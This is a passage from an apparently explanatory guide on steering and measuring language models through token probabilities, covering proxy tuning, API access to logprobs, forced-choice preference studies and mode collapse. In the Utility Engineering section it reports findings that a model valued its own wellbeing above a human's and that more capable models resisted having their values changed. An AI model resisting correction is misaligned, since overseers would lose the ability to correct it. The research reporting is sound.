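The search starts over for each prompt. The model writes a batch of replies, a reward model scores them, and the software adjusts the vectors to favour tokens from the better replies. A penalty discourages changes that move the probabilities too far. It is half the variance of the logit changes, weighted by the original probabilities, which is close to the KL divergence when the changes are small. If the logit of "salty" rises by 0.2, the penalty is 0.0016 and the KL divergence is 0.0018. If it rises by 2, they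 are 0.16 and 0.38, so the approximation no longer holds.

Entesari and colleagues compared this with drawing the same number of replies from the unmodified model and keeping the best one. On questions from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, the best reward rose for all four models, for example from 9.81 to 10.25 for the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4. On programming problems, the share of tests passed rose from 70.3 to 73.9 per cent for the smallest model but stayed at 73.3 per cent for Llama 3 8B.

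The penalty kept the steered distribution closer to the original without lowering the reward. In a test on 100 prompts, the divergence between the two distributions was 48 with the penalty and 162 without it. However, the same reward model guided the search and scored the preference replies, so some of that gain may come from exploiting the model's quirks. The search also took 256 or 1,024 replies per prompt, and the vectors it found apply only to that prompt, whereas the computation used for fine-tuning benefits every later prompt.

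### Weighing the two

A shift is easier to reverse than fine-tuning, because the software can change its strength for each request or switch it off.

Shifting usually takes more computation per token than running a fine-tuned model. Proxy tuning runs one large model and two small ones instead of a single model. Liu and colleagues found that generation took 2.3 to 2.5 times as long for a 13B model and 1.4 to 1.6 times as long for a 70B model. Speculative decoding, with the small tuned model writing the drafts, can recover much of the lost speed. In one test by Mitchell and colleagues, it raised the speed of a steered 70B model from 6.1 to 15.1 tokens per second without changing the output, while the ordinary 70B chat model generated 9.3. Nudging adds about 15 per cent to the base model's running time if the software reuses earlier computations.

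Fine-tuning takes a lot of computation up front but adds none for each token generated. Fei and colleagues note that the reinforcement learning stage for Tulu 3, a model with 405 billion parameters, took 11,776 hours of GPU time. If shifting logits made generation take 50 per cent more GPU time, the extra time would equal that training time after about 23,500 GPU hours of ordinary generation. A busy service would reach that point quickly, but someone testing a few ideas might never reach it.

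Adding logits also requires the models to share a vocabulary, since each logit has to refer to the same token in every model. Nudging avoids this by exchanging whole words, and Fei and colleagues successfully used a Llama 2 chat model to steer Gemma 2. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) converts each model's predictions into predictions of single bytes, the small units in which computers store text. It used this method to steer Llama 3.1 8B with two OLMo 2 models of 1 billion parameters each, and the steered model consistently beat both the Llama base model and the small tuned model.

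New knowledge is harder to transfer than style. Liu and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on recent news articles, which raised its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about current events from 28.4 to 37.2 per cent. They then added the resulting change in its scores for the four answer options to GPT-3.5's scores. This raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 54.2 to 56.5 per cent, about a quarter of the small model's gain. The test was favourable, because the researchers had found the articles by searching for the test questions. The method can add only knowledge the small model has learned, and the small model must run alongside the large one whenever that knowledge is needed.

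A borrowed shift has more chances to go wrong in a long text. The KL divergence between two distributions over whole texts is the sum of the average divergences at each token. If a steered model differs from a properly fine-tuned one by 0.01 per token, the total is 2 after 200 tokens and 100 after 10,000. Much of that may be harmless variation in wording. But in the Qwen experiments, about 30 misplaced tokens erased all of SimpleRL's gains from training, and proxy tuning fell furthest behind the real chat model on maths, where each step depends on the last. Liu and colleagues limited most replies to 512 tokens, far fewer than a reasoning model may write before it answers. For long chains of reasoning, fine-tuning the model that will write them is safer.

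## Which models still allow access to their token probabilities?

Someone who downloads an open-weight model can use every method described so far. Users of a commercial model have only the settings its provider offers, and in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic removed most of these settings from their strongest models.

OpenAI's API used to be fairly open. OpenAI says its older Completions service could return the probabilities of alternative tokens at each position. Users could also set a temperature, a top-p cut-off and a logit bias. Bigelow and colleagues used this kind of access to look for forks in GPT-3.5's answers, and Liu and colleagues used it to add recent news to the same model. Anthropic's API didn't return token probabilities, but it let users set temperature, top-p and top-k, and write the start of the model's reply, called a prefill.

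### What is left on GPT-6

GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September 2026 without custom temperature, top-p or logprobs, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*. Users also can't switch off reasoning in Astra or in GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper model released later that month.

OpenAI's guide *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove temperature, top-p and logprobs from any request that uses reasoning. This implies that the settings still work with reasoning off, which GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna allow. GPT-6.1 Sol does not allow reasoning to be turned off, so a developer who upgrades to it from GPT-6 Sol loses access to logprobs.

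The guide doesn't list logit bias among the settings to remove, but GPT-6 may still not accept it. A developer can test this by setting a bias of −100 on a very common token, such as the one for "the", and seeing whether the API returns an error, ignores the bias or drops the word. Even where a bias works, it is much harder to use without logprobs. The formula for the bias that gives a token a 50 per cent probability uses the token's current probability, so without it the user has to find the right bias by trial and error.

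Google's cloud service Vertex AI returned logprobs for several Gemini models in 2025. Support varied by model, so anyone planning to use logprobs from a newer Gemini model should check its documentation.

### How Claude's settings disappeared

Anthropic removed its settings in steps:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| August 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 accepts a custom temperature or top-p, but not both |
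| February 2026 | Opus 4.6 rejects prefills |
| April 2026 | Opus 4.7 rejects any temperature, top-p or top-k other than the default |
| June 2026 | Sonnet 5, a mid-sized model, rejects prefills and custom sampling settings |
| 7 October 2026 | Haiku 5.5, the small model, drops both as well |
| 21 October 2026 | A new version of the API rejects the three sampling settings on every model |

Anthropic's *Release Notes* for 2025 describe the first step, its *Claude Platform release notes* describe the October steps, and its instructions for moving to Claude Opus 5 describe the others.

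The last change is stricter than the earlier ones. Anthropic's *API versions* lists the three settings as removed, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic API Version Rejects Requests With Three Sampling Fields* (2026) reports that a request that includes any of them fails, even with the default value. Developers can avoid this for now by staying on the previous API version, from 2023, where older models such as Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 still accept a custom temperature.

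That exception will last only until Anthropic retires the older models. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic commits to keeping Opus 4.6 until at least 5 February 2027 and Sonnet 4.6 until at least 17 February. Opus 4.5, the last Opus model to accept a prefill, is due to be retired on 22 January. Haiku 4.5 also accepts prefills, but Anthropic's commitment to keep it available has already expired.

Middlemen can hide these changes. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, accepts a custom temperature for Claude Sonnet 5 and then ignores it. OpenRouter documents this, but the request succeeds without a warning. A researcher who used OpenRouter to compare Sonnet 5 at temperatures of 0.2 and 1 would get both samples at the same temperature, and might conclude that temperature has no effect.

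### What providers offer instead

Anthropic recommends prompting instead of the sampling settings, and system prompts or structured outputs instead of prefills. OpenAI still supports structured outputs on GPT-6. Structured outputs let a user restrict the form of a reply and limit a field to a few permitted values, much as a mask does. But they can't make one permitted value somewhat more likely than another, and they don't show how likely each one was.

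Both companies also let developers choose how much effort the model puts into reasoning, with levels such as "low", "high" and "max". This replaces some of what researchers did by forcing "Wait" or an end-of-thinking marker, but it doesn't let developers choose any of the tokens. GPT-6 also accepts new instructions while it is working, a form of prompting that OpenAI calls "mid-turn steering".

Claude's reasoning is especially hard to edit. Claude Opus 5 omits the text of its reasoning from its replies by default, and users who ask to see it get a summary. When a program returns the reasoning to the API so that the model can continue a task, the API rejects any block that the program has altered. Researchers therefore can't use Claude Opus 5 to repeat the experiment in which Muennighoff and colleagues added "Wait" to a model's reasoning.

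### Why did they remove access?

OpenAI and Anthropic give no reason in their guides. Anthropic, which withdrew the temperature setting, does point out that a temperature of 0 never guaranteed identical replies. This removes one common argument for keeping the setting.

In 2024, security researchers gave providers a reason to restrict logprobs. A model computes all its logits from a much smaller number of final activations, so the logits can't vary independently. Somebody who collects the full set of logits for many prompts will eventually find that every new set is a weighted sum of earlier ones. The number of sets collected before this happens reveals the number of final activations, which is a good clue to the model's size.

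If an API allows logit bias, users can find any token's probability even when the API returns only the few highest logprobs. Adding a large bias to a token puts it among those returned, and Finlayson's method then recovers its original probability.

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used this approach to recover the final layer of two small OpenAI models, apart from an unavoidable ambiguity in its coordinates. They also found the number of final activations in GPT-3.5 Turbo. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) independently estimated the same number in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. They pointed out that customers can also use the pattern in a model's logits to check whether a provider has quietly replaced the model.

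OpenAI and Google changed their APIs after Carlini and colleagues warned them. OpenAI stopped logit bias from affecting the returned logprobs, which blocked the cheapest attacks, but users could still set a logit bias and request logprobs.

The leak is therefore a weak explanation for the 2026 changes. OpenAI had already found a narrower fix, and its GPT-6 guide implies that GPT-6 Luna still returns logprobs with reasoning off. If OpenAI were mainly trying to hide Luna's final layer, it would presumably have removed logprobs in both modes. Anthropic also had no obvious reason to remove temperature because of the leak, since its API didn't return logprobs.

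Watermarking may be another reason Anthropic removed custom sampling settings. In November 2026, Anthropic announced that text from Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6 and Mythos 5 carries a watermark, but that text from Sonnet 4.6 might lack it if the request used custom settings. Fixed settings therefore seem to make the watermark more reliable. However, Anthropic doesn't give this as its reason, and it removed the settings from Opus 4.7 more than six months before the announcement.

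### Probabilities for a fixed list of answers

OpenAI brought back a limited kind of probability in October 2026 with its Decisions API, which entered public beta on 6 October and became generally available on 22 October. The API doesn't write text. OpenAI's *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (2026) describes it as a version of GPT-6 Luna for questions with a bounded set of answers, up to ten times as fast as ordinary use of Luna.

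Services of this kind are called decision models, and OpenAI's was not the first. *OpenAI lancia Decisions API* (2026), an Italian news article, names earlier ones from TypeSafe, Perplexity and Cloudflare, and explains the three types of question that OpenAI's version accepts:

- A *predicate* asks whether something is true. Given a photo of a product, the model might return a probability of 0.92 that it has visible damage.
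- A *choice* asks for one option from a list. For a customer who writes that they were charged twice, the model might choose the billing department with a probability of 0.95.
- A *score* places something on a scale, such as the severity of a fault. The result is the average of the levels, weighted by their probabilities.

A program can then act on the number, for example by forwarding the message automatically if the number is above a threshold and otherwise asking a person to check the message.

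These probabilities differ from a next-token distribution in several ways. First, they cover only the answers the developer listed. Suppose a text-writing model would start its reply to the customer with "Sorry" 68 per cent of the time, "billing" 30 per cent, and "shipping" and "technical" 1 per cent each. If the developer allows only the three departments, "billing" rises to 94 per cent. That figure compares billing with the other two departments, but doesn't show that the model would probably have apologised. OpenAI recommends including an option such as "other", because otherwise a message that suits no department is still assigned to one.

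Nikunj Handa, who heads OpenAI's API, told TechCrunch that the team had also retuned Luna to make it faster and cheaper to run, according to UA.News' *OpenAI opens Decisions API to all customers*. A probability of 0.95 for "billing" may therefore differ from the probability that the ordinary GPT-6 Luna would give that answer.

A score can lose still more information, because different sets of probabilities can give the same average. On a scale from 1 to 3, probabilities of 10, 60 and 30 per cent give an average of 2.2, and so do probabilities of 40, 0 and 60 per cent, although the middle level is the most likely in the first set and has no chance in the second.

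Most importantly for steering, the developer can't change the probabilities and have the model continue from the result. The nearest substitute is to have another model write several drafts and use the Decisions API to pick one. At $0.10 per million input tokens, reading eight drafts of 500 tokens each would cost only about 0.04 cents. But as with choosing between finished branches in Loom, picking one of eight drafts supplies at most 3 bits of information.

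### What open-weight models still permit

Anyone running a downloaded model can read every logit at every position, add any bias or mask, edit the model's reasoning, and combine its logits with another model's. This is why most of the experiments on contrastive steering, proxy tuning and sampling rules used downloadable models such as Llama, Qwen and Gemma.

A downloaded model also stays available, so researchers can repeat an experiment on it years later. Anthropic acknowledges that when it retires a model, researchers lose access to it for ongoing and comparative studies, and it hopes to make past models available to the public again at some point.

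The main obstacle is hardware. A model with 32 billion parameters takes about 64 gigabytes of memory at the usual 2 bytes per parameter, and one with 70 billion takes about 140. Compressing the weights to 4 bits each cuts these figures to a quarter but may reduce the model's quality.

People without such hardware can pay a company to run the model, but then they depend on that company's API again. The company may return only a few logprobs per position or refuse prefills, even though the weights are public, so users of tools such as *logitloom* have to choose a host as well as a model.

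### Studying the strongest models from outside

Researchers can still estimate some probabilities on a closed model by sending the same prompt many times and counting how often each reply appears. This works well for common outcomes. If a model gives an answer about half the time, 400 replies measure that share with a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, so 400 requests, each with a 200-token prompt and 500 tokens of reasoning and reply, would cost about $9.

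Rare outcomes are much more expensive to measure. If the answer appears once in 1,000 replies, estimating its probability with a standard error of 10 per cent of its value takes about 100,000 replies, which would cost about $2,160. If the answer is one token long and the model doesn't reason first, a single request with logprobs could provide that probability, as long as the token is among those returned.

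Logprobs would be less useful for the final answers of a model that reasons first, because the probability of each answer depends on the reasoning before it. Suppose the model reasons its way to "yes" in 70 per cent of attempts and to "no" in the rest, then writes the answer it reached with 99 per cent probability. The logprob from a single attempt would make the model look almost certain, although it answers "yes" only about 70 per cent of the time. Running the prompt many times and counting the answers would give a better estimate of that rate.

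Counting replies can't show where the reasoning forked, or what would have happened if the model had chosen a less likely token there. It also provides no logits to combine with another model's. Outside researchers therefore can't repeat Bigelow and colleagues' experiments on GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, or test amplified prompts on them. OpenAI and Anthropic presumably still can, since their software has to compute the next-token probabilities to choose each token.

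The usual alternative is to study an open-weight model and assume that closed models behave similarly. But in the weak-student test by Dong and colleagues, two open models of the same size behaved very differently under the same prompt, so neither is a safe guide to a closed model whose size and training are secret.

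## Do token probabilities show what a model prefers?

Researchers who can read a model's token probabilities can use them to study the model as well as to steer it. But a token can be probable for reasons other than the model's preferences. A model that gives "Rome" 80 per cent and "Oslo" 20 per cent when it has to name a holiday destination does not necessarily prefer Rome.

### Prediction, belief and preference

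Sometimes a high probability is only a prediction about the text. After "Sherlock Holmes lived at 221B", the token "Baker" is nearly certain because many texts continue that way. This doesn't mean the model treats Holmes as a real person.

A high probability can also reflect something the model treats as true, though only in the sense that it gives the same answer wherever the text calls for a correct one. "Canberra" should have a high probability after any quiz question about Australia's capital. "Sydney" should become more likely in a story where a schoolboy who never studies answers the same question. The model has the same information about Australia in both cases, but it is predicting a different text.

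No fact settles whether Rome is better than Oslo, so saying that a model prefers Rome has to mean that it keeps choosing Rome when the wording, order and setting change. Even if it does, the 80 per cent probability it gives Rome might be a prediction of what most people would write.

Pretraining rewards only prediction. Anyone who wants to learn about beliefs or preferences has to infer them from how the predictions change between contexts.

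### Whose preference is it?

A common view of base models is that their distributions mix many possible speakers:

p(token) = sum over speakers of p(speaker, given the text) × p(token, given the speaker)

Suppose the text is "My favourite season is". Skiers make up 40 per cent of its plausible authors and would write "winter" 70 per cent of the time, while everyone else would write it 10 per cent of the time. The model should give "winter" 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.1, or 34 per cent. If the text begins with "I waxed my skis this morning", skiers might make up 95 per cent of the plausible authors, and "winter" rises to 67 per cent. Both figures are averages over the plausible authors, so they don't measure the model's own preference or that of any single author.

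Post-training may change this, because developers train the model to write as a single character, the assistant. On this view, the token probabilities come to describe that character's choices. Developers specify some of the assistant's traits, such as honesty and friendliness, and the model fills in the rest from its training text. The assistant could therefore have a favourite film that no developer chose.

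People who accept this view still disagree about whether only the character has goals, or whether the model also has different goals of its own, like an actor playing a part. Asking the model what it prefers can't settle this, because the reply would come from the character either way.

### Measuring a preference with two labels

The usual way to measure a preference is a forced choice. A prompt offers X as option A and Y as option B and asks for one letter, and the researcher compares the logits of the two letters. Models often favour a letter or a position whatever it contains, so the researcher then swaps X and Y and asks again. If the bias adds the same amount each time, X's lead over Y is:

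lead when X comes first = preference + position bias

lead when X comes second = preference − position bias

Suppose X's logit is 1.5 higher than Y's when X comes first and 0.5 lower when X comes second. Half the sum of 1.5 and −0.5 gives a preference for X of 0.5, and half their difference gives a bias towards the first option of 1.0. Without the bias, the model would choose X over Y 62 per cent of the time. With the bias, greedy decoding would pick whichever option came first, because the bias is larger than the preference.

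In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) used this method on twelve models that answered without reasoning first. Each model chose between two investments, described by their expected return and standard deviation, a measure of risk. Buchanan and Foster read the logits of the seven open-weight models and relied mainly on repeated samples for the five commercial ones.

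Drawing a token with softmax is mathematically the same as a standard economic model of choice in which each option has a fixed utility, or value to the chooser. Random noise is added to each utility, and the chooser takes the option with the highest total. If the noise follows a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, softmax gives the exact probability of each choice. The logits are the utilities, and the temperature sets the size of the noise.

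The equivalence is exact, but it holds for every token a model writes, including "Baker" after "221B", so it can't show that a logit is a utility. That depends on whether the choices behave like preferences, which Buchanan and Foster also tested. The table below gives some of their results. The first column, calculated from their index of label bias, gives the favoured label's average share when both options were the same investment. The last column measures whether the odds between two investments stayed the same when a third, worse than both, was added. A score of 1 means no change.

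| Model | Favoured label, identical options | Consistent rankings of three options | Stability when a worse option is added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58% | 99% | 0.92 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 60% | 99% | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 87% | 100% | 0.76 |
| Qwen3 14B | 100% | 98% | 0.32 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | 97% | 0.12 |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 0.30 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 96% | 86% | 0.50 |

After correction for position, every model chose an investment with a higher return and lower risk over a worse one. The rankings were mostly consistent, but the strength of the preferences was much less stable. A score of 0.12 means that the irrelevant third option changes the odds between the other two by a factor of about 15.

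All twelve models were averse to risk, but to different degrees. Buchanan and Foster describe the value of an investment as its expected return minus β times the sum of the squared expected return and the squared standard deviation, so a larger β means more aversion to risk. Their estimates of β range from 0.0031 for Qwen3 8B to 0.0114 for Ministral 3 8B. With these estimates, the formula predicts different choices between a 5 per cent expected return with a standard deviation of 10 and a 12 per cent expected return with a standard deviation of 40. Qwen3 8B would choose the riskier investment, because the values are 4.6 and 6.6, while Ministral 3 8B would choose the safer one, because the values are 3.6 and −7.9.

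The size of a logit gap doesn't show which of two models has the stronger preference. The same difference in value moved Gemma 4's logits nearly forty times as far as those of Llama 3.1 8B.

### Utility Engineering

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) applied forced choice to a much wider range of subjects. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer. They asked each question ten times in each order and counted the answers.

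They then fitted a utility to each outcome, with a mean μ and a variance σ² to allow for inconsistent answers. The predicted chance that the model chooses x over y is:

p(x over y) = Φ((μ of x − μ of y) / √(σ² of x + σ² of y))

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. It maps 0 to 50 per cent and 1 to 84 per cent. If x has a mean of 1.0 and y a mean of 0.2, each with a variance of 0.5, the model should choose x 79 per cent of the time.

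Mazeika and colleagues fitted the utilities to 8,965 of the 124,750 possible pairs and tested them on pairs they had held back. In the version published at NeurIPS, they report that the fitted utilities predicted GPT-4o's choice in 92.0 per cent of the held-back pairs, compared with 50.3 per cent for a program that answered at random. The utilities fitted more capable models better. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which the model chooses x over y, y over z, and z over x.

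This is strong evidence that the answers follow a stable ranking, but it doesn't show whose ranking it is. The researchers also had Llama 3.3 70B answer as various American politicians, with prompts such as "You are Joe Biden", and fitted utilities to those answers in the same way. The rankings for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, while those for Sanders and Donald Trump correlated at 0.13. One model can therefore produce very different rankings for different characters.

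Some of the rankings were disturbing. GPT-4o appeared to value its own wellbeing above a middle-class American's, and to value one Japanese life about as much as ten American lives. More capable models were more opposed to having their values changed, though they were also more opposed to gaining power by coercion.

Mazeika and colleagues calculated the figure of ten lives to one from fitted curves, not by asking the model to make that trade. For each country, they fitted a curve in which the utility of saving N people is a × ln(N) + b, then worked out what numbers of people would have equal utility. If two countries both have an a of 0.25 and their b values differ by 0.58, the exchange rate is exp(0.58 / 0.25), or about 10 to 1. But with variances of 0.5, a gap of 0.58 means only that the model picks the favoured country 72 per cent of the time when the numbers are equal. Halving the gap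 would reduce the exchange rate to about 3 to 1. A fairly mild tendency can thus produce an alarming ratio, and a small error in the fit can change the ratio a lot.

The question is also ambiguous because it asks which state of the world the model would prefer, without saying that choosing one group means the other group dies. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that each model has to supply its own background assumptions. If training left a model believing that cancer had already been cured, it might place little value on news of a cure. Similarly, news that somebody has been saved might imply different things about the rest of the world depending on the country.

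### When "no preference" is an option

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that the forced choice had created the differences between countries. They had GPT-4o compare every pair of the same 11 countries, in both orders, on both a four-point scale, which made the model lean towards one country, and a five-point scale, which had "no preference" in the middle.

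GPT-4o again favoured some countries over others on the four-point scale, but it chose "no preference" for every pair on the five-point scale. Khan and colleagues conclude that such answers depend largely on how the researcher asks.

The results themselves don't conflict. Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that a model may deny valuing one country's people above another's if asked outright. They regard the forced answers as the better guide to its values. The model could have learned the denial in post-training, much as a person may learn to deny a prejudice. Still, "no preference" is a real answer to a question about human lives, and a researcher who removes that option can't claim the model refused to treat people equally. The forced answers show a consistent tendency, since random answers would not produce a ranking, but they don't show that the tendency would affect a decision in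 which the model was free to treat both groups alike.

The two groups also disagree about what position bias means. When GPT-4o chose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option was listed first. It always chose the money when the sum was $10,000 and the car when the sum was $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues interpret "always A" as a sign of indifference, because the format has no answer for "no preference". Averaging the two orders turns such cases into a 50–50 split, and this made the fitted utilities more accurate.

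A constant bias towards "A" would produce the same pattern, because it would override any preference weaker than itself. Suppose the bias is 6 logits and the preference for the car is 0.5. The car wins 99.8 per cent of the time when it comes first and 0.4 per cent when it comes second. The average is 50.1 per cent, which looks like indifference, but averaging the logit differences would give the preference of 0.5.

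Logits can help decide between the two explanations. If "always A" meant indifference, the corrected gap should stay near zero over a range of sums and then jump. If a constant bias hid a weak preference, the gap should change steadily as the sum rose. The investment choices fit a constant bias better. In the open-weight models Buchanan and Foster tested, a formula with no jumps explained 89 to 98 per cent of the variation in the corrected gaps. Nobody seems to have run the same test on choices between human lives, so some of those counted as indifference may be weak preferences.

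### Labels, synonyms and opening words

Bias towards a label affects ordinary tests as well. In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) found this bias in 20 models on three benchmarks. They traced it mainly to the label tokens themselves, since a model may give "A" more probability than "C" before the content of the options has any effect. Their correction, PriDe, rearranges the options in a small number of questions to estimate how much each label gains on average. It then subtracts that amount from the scores on the remaining questions, so the model doesn't have to be asked every question in every order.

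Scoring answers instead of labels causes another problem, because an answer's probability is split among the different words for it. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, give the example of "computer" and "PC". Suppose a model is asked what it would most like to receive, and it gives "computer" 25 per cent, "PC" 20 per cent and "bicycle" 30 per cent. A researcher who compares only "computer" with "bicycle" would conclude that the model prefers the bicycle, although the two words for a computer add up to 45 per cent.

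Holtzman and colleagues propose comparing each answer's probability with its usual probability in that kind of task. If the question raises "computer" from its usual 5 per cent to 25 per cent, and "bicycle" from 10 per cent to 30 per cent, it has made "computer" five times as likely and "bicycle" only three times as likely. This corrects for how common each word is in general. But the result measures only how much the prompt raised each answer's probability, so it would not show a preference for bicycles that the model had in every context.

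*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) shows that adding the probability of synonyms to the runner-up can't move it into first place if all the strings outside the list have less total probability than the gap between the top two listed answers. In the example, "computer" and "bicycle" are only 5 points apart and 45 per cent of the probability is on strings outside the list, so synonyms could change the ranking.

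Labels avoid most of this problem because "A" has no synonyms, but the model may not start its reply with a label. As in the example of the customer who was charged twice, comparing only the listed options then leaves out the reply the model would probably write, such as "I can't choose between people's lives".

*My Answer is C* (2024) compared first-token probabilities with the written answers of instruction-tuned models and found that they disagreed more than 60 per cent of the time in some cases. The disagreement was worst on sensitive questions, which models often refuse to answer. The first-token method also depended more on the format of the prompt and had a stronger label bias. A follow-up, *Look at the Text* (2024), found that the written answers were more stable than the first-token answers when the researchers changed the questions or the order of the options.

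Buchanan and Foster reduced the problem by putting "I choose Option" before the model's answer. Most models then gave nearly all their probability to the labels, but Llama 3.1 70B still gave about a quarter to other tokens. The prefill also makes refusing harder, so it has some of the same drawbacks as removing "no preference" from the list.

### Calibration

Probabilities are easier to interpret when there is a right answer. A model is well calibrated if the answers it assigns a 70 per cent probability are correct about 70 per cent of the time. Pretraining encourages calibration. If an answer is right 70 per cent of the time, a model that gives it 70 per cent has an average penalty of 0.61, while one that gives it 99 per cent averages 1.39.

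Post-training can undo the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Under the formula for ideal reward training in the section on fine-tuning, a reward that adds 2 to an answer's logit raises its probability from 70 to about 95 per cent without making the answer more likely to be right. OpenAI reported this kind of damage in its 2023 technical report on GPT-4. On a set of multiple-choice questions, the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy rose from 0.7 to 7.4 percentage points after post-training.

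Researchers can't check a preference against a record of correct answers. If a model gives Rome 80 per cent as its preferred city, they can't tell whether the figure should have been 60. They can test only whether it agrees with the model's other choices. The same limit applies to services that return probabilities for a fixed list of answers, such as OpenAI's Decisions API, when the question is a matter of taste.

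### Models that reason first

A reasoning model's answer token is nearly certain by the time the model writes it, so researchers have to look for a preference in how often the model reaches each conclusion over many runs. They still have to swap the order of the options. Suppose the model chooses X in 80 per cent of runs when X comes first and in 40 per cent when it comes second. The log-odds are 1.39 and −0.41. Their average gives a preference of 0.5 for X, and half their difference gives a position bias of 0.9 towards the first option.

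With 100 runs in each order, the standard error of that preference is about 0.16. With ten in each order, the number Mazeika and colleagues used, it would be about 0.5, as large as the preference. They could use so few because they fitted all the outcomes together, so each utility drew on many comparisons, but ten runs are too few for a single comparison. Runs that end in a refusal or a tie need to be counted separately, because dropping them would turn the question back into a forced choice.

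Reasoning may also change the preference. Khan and colleagues had models rate pairs of job application letters that expressed different cultural values. Asking the models for reasons before the rating significantly changed the results on three of the six cultural dimensions studied. Results from models that answer immediately, such as those in the investment study, may therefore not hold when the same models reason first.

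### Testing a claim about preferences

Anyone who claims that a model prefers X to Y should first show that the preference holds when the two options swap places. Reporting the preference and the position bias separately is better than reporting only the average, because a preference of 0.5 is less convincing when the bias is 6 than when it is 0.1.

A preference should also survive a change of wording, but the evidence that models' preferences do is mixed. Mazeika and colleagues translated their questions into six other languages, added typing errors, changed the labels and placed the questions after long passages of computer code. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini remained highly correlated across these changes. Khan and colleagues took 180 questions from international opinion surveys and reversed the order of the answers, or asked for a number instead of the answer's text. The models'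 answers often shifted by more than the typical difference between countries in the human data.

Both results can be right. In a list that includes a kayak and an asteroid hitting the Earth, some very large differences in utility can keep a correlation high even if many close comparisons change. A claim about a close comparison, such as one between two nationalities, needs its own test with several wordings.

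Another check is whether the model makes the same choice in free text. Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a fire at a particular museum, and compared the replies with the model's utilities for the possible answers. The largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 per cent of the time, but Llama 3.1 8B did so only 36.6 per cent of the time. Forced choices clearly carry some information about what the larger models will write, but they often fail to predict it.

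The hardest test of a preference is whether it affects what the model does. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) first repeated the forced-choice method on seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Qwen3.6 Plus. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of the held-out choices, so the earlier finding of coherent rankings also holds for these newer models.

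They then asked the same models to write essays, grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations for a competition. The prompt said that if the model's entry won, a sponsor would fund a certain outcome. In half the prompts this was an outcome that the model had ranked highly, and in the other half it was one that the model had ranked low. AI judges compared the entries without seeing the prompts. These are the shares of comparisons won by the first condition in each row, leaving out ties:

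| Comparison | Share won |
|---|---|
| preferred outcome against dispreferred outcome | 51.2% |
| instruction to make a strong effort against none | 76.8% |
| "world-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.5% |

The preferred outcomes made no detectable difference to the win rate, and the margin of error rules out an average above about 54 per cent. The other rows show that the models could have written better and that the judges would have noticed. The last row suggests that the models did not simply ignore what the sponsor would fund.

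This is good evidence that rankings from forced choices don't act as incentives to work harder, but weaker evidence that they have no effect on behaviour. A person may prefer one charity to another yet write equally well for both. Zhou and Ackerman cite a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted their advice on donations and which requests they refused, though the effects on task performance were mixed.

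Testing which task a model chooses is closer to the original measurement than testing how hard it works for a reward. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) offers models pairs of real tasks and has them carry out the ones they choose. *Mind the Gap* (2026) finds that the way researchers ask for a preference affects how far the answer differs from the model's choices in context, so the result can still depend on the set-up. The most useful test therefore resembles the decision the model will face, including any option to decline.

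## What do the probabilities reveal about a model's trained habits?

Habits are easier to measure than preferences, because a researcher only needs to know what a model tends to write, and counting replies is often enough to find out. But a handful of replies can't show whether a model nearly always writes the same thing or just happened to this time, and they almost certainly won't include something the model writes once in a million attempts. Token probabilities can help with both problems.

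### Replies that hardly vary

In *Mysteries of mode collapse*, Janus (2022) asked two OpenAI models "Are bugs real?" at a temperature of 1. The replies from davinci, the original GPT-3 base model, varied, while text-davinci-002, a post-trained model, kept answering that there was no one answer to the question. The post-trained model often gave the next token a probability above 99 per cent. At 99 per cent per token, twenty tokens in a row come out the same 82 per cent of the time. Janus called this *mode collapse*, after a fault in an older kind of image generator.

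The stock answer might have come from training examples about controversial subjects, but other cases are harder to explain that way. Janus asked for a story, in the style of an internet forum, about a lawyer hired to represent a Google chatbot. In version after version, the narrator walked out just as the story was starting. When asked for a random number between 0 and 100, the base model spread its probability fairly evenly, with 42 slightly more likely. The post-trained model's most likely answer was usually 97, 33 or 42, with a probability between about 10 and 70 per cent.

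Janus also edited replies partway through and let the model continue at temperature 0. The model usually incorporated the edit and then returned to the same ending. After Janus inserted a sentence about people who mistake shadows for substance, the final sentence was still identical. Janus called such endings "attractors" and found none in the base model.

The post originally blamed the collapse on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), described in the section on fine-tuning. Janus later added a correction, because OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 that way. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* (2023) explains that OpenAI had fine-tuned it on highly rated samples, and found more collapse in this model than in one trained with RLHF. The post's observations stand, but they are not evidence that reinforcement learning caused the collapse.

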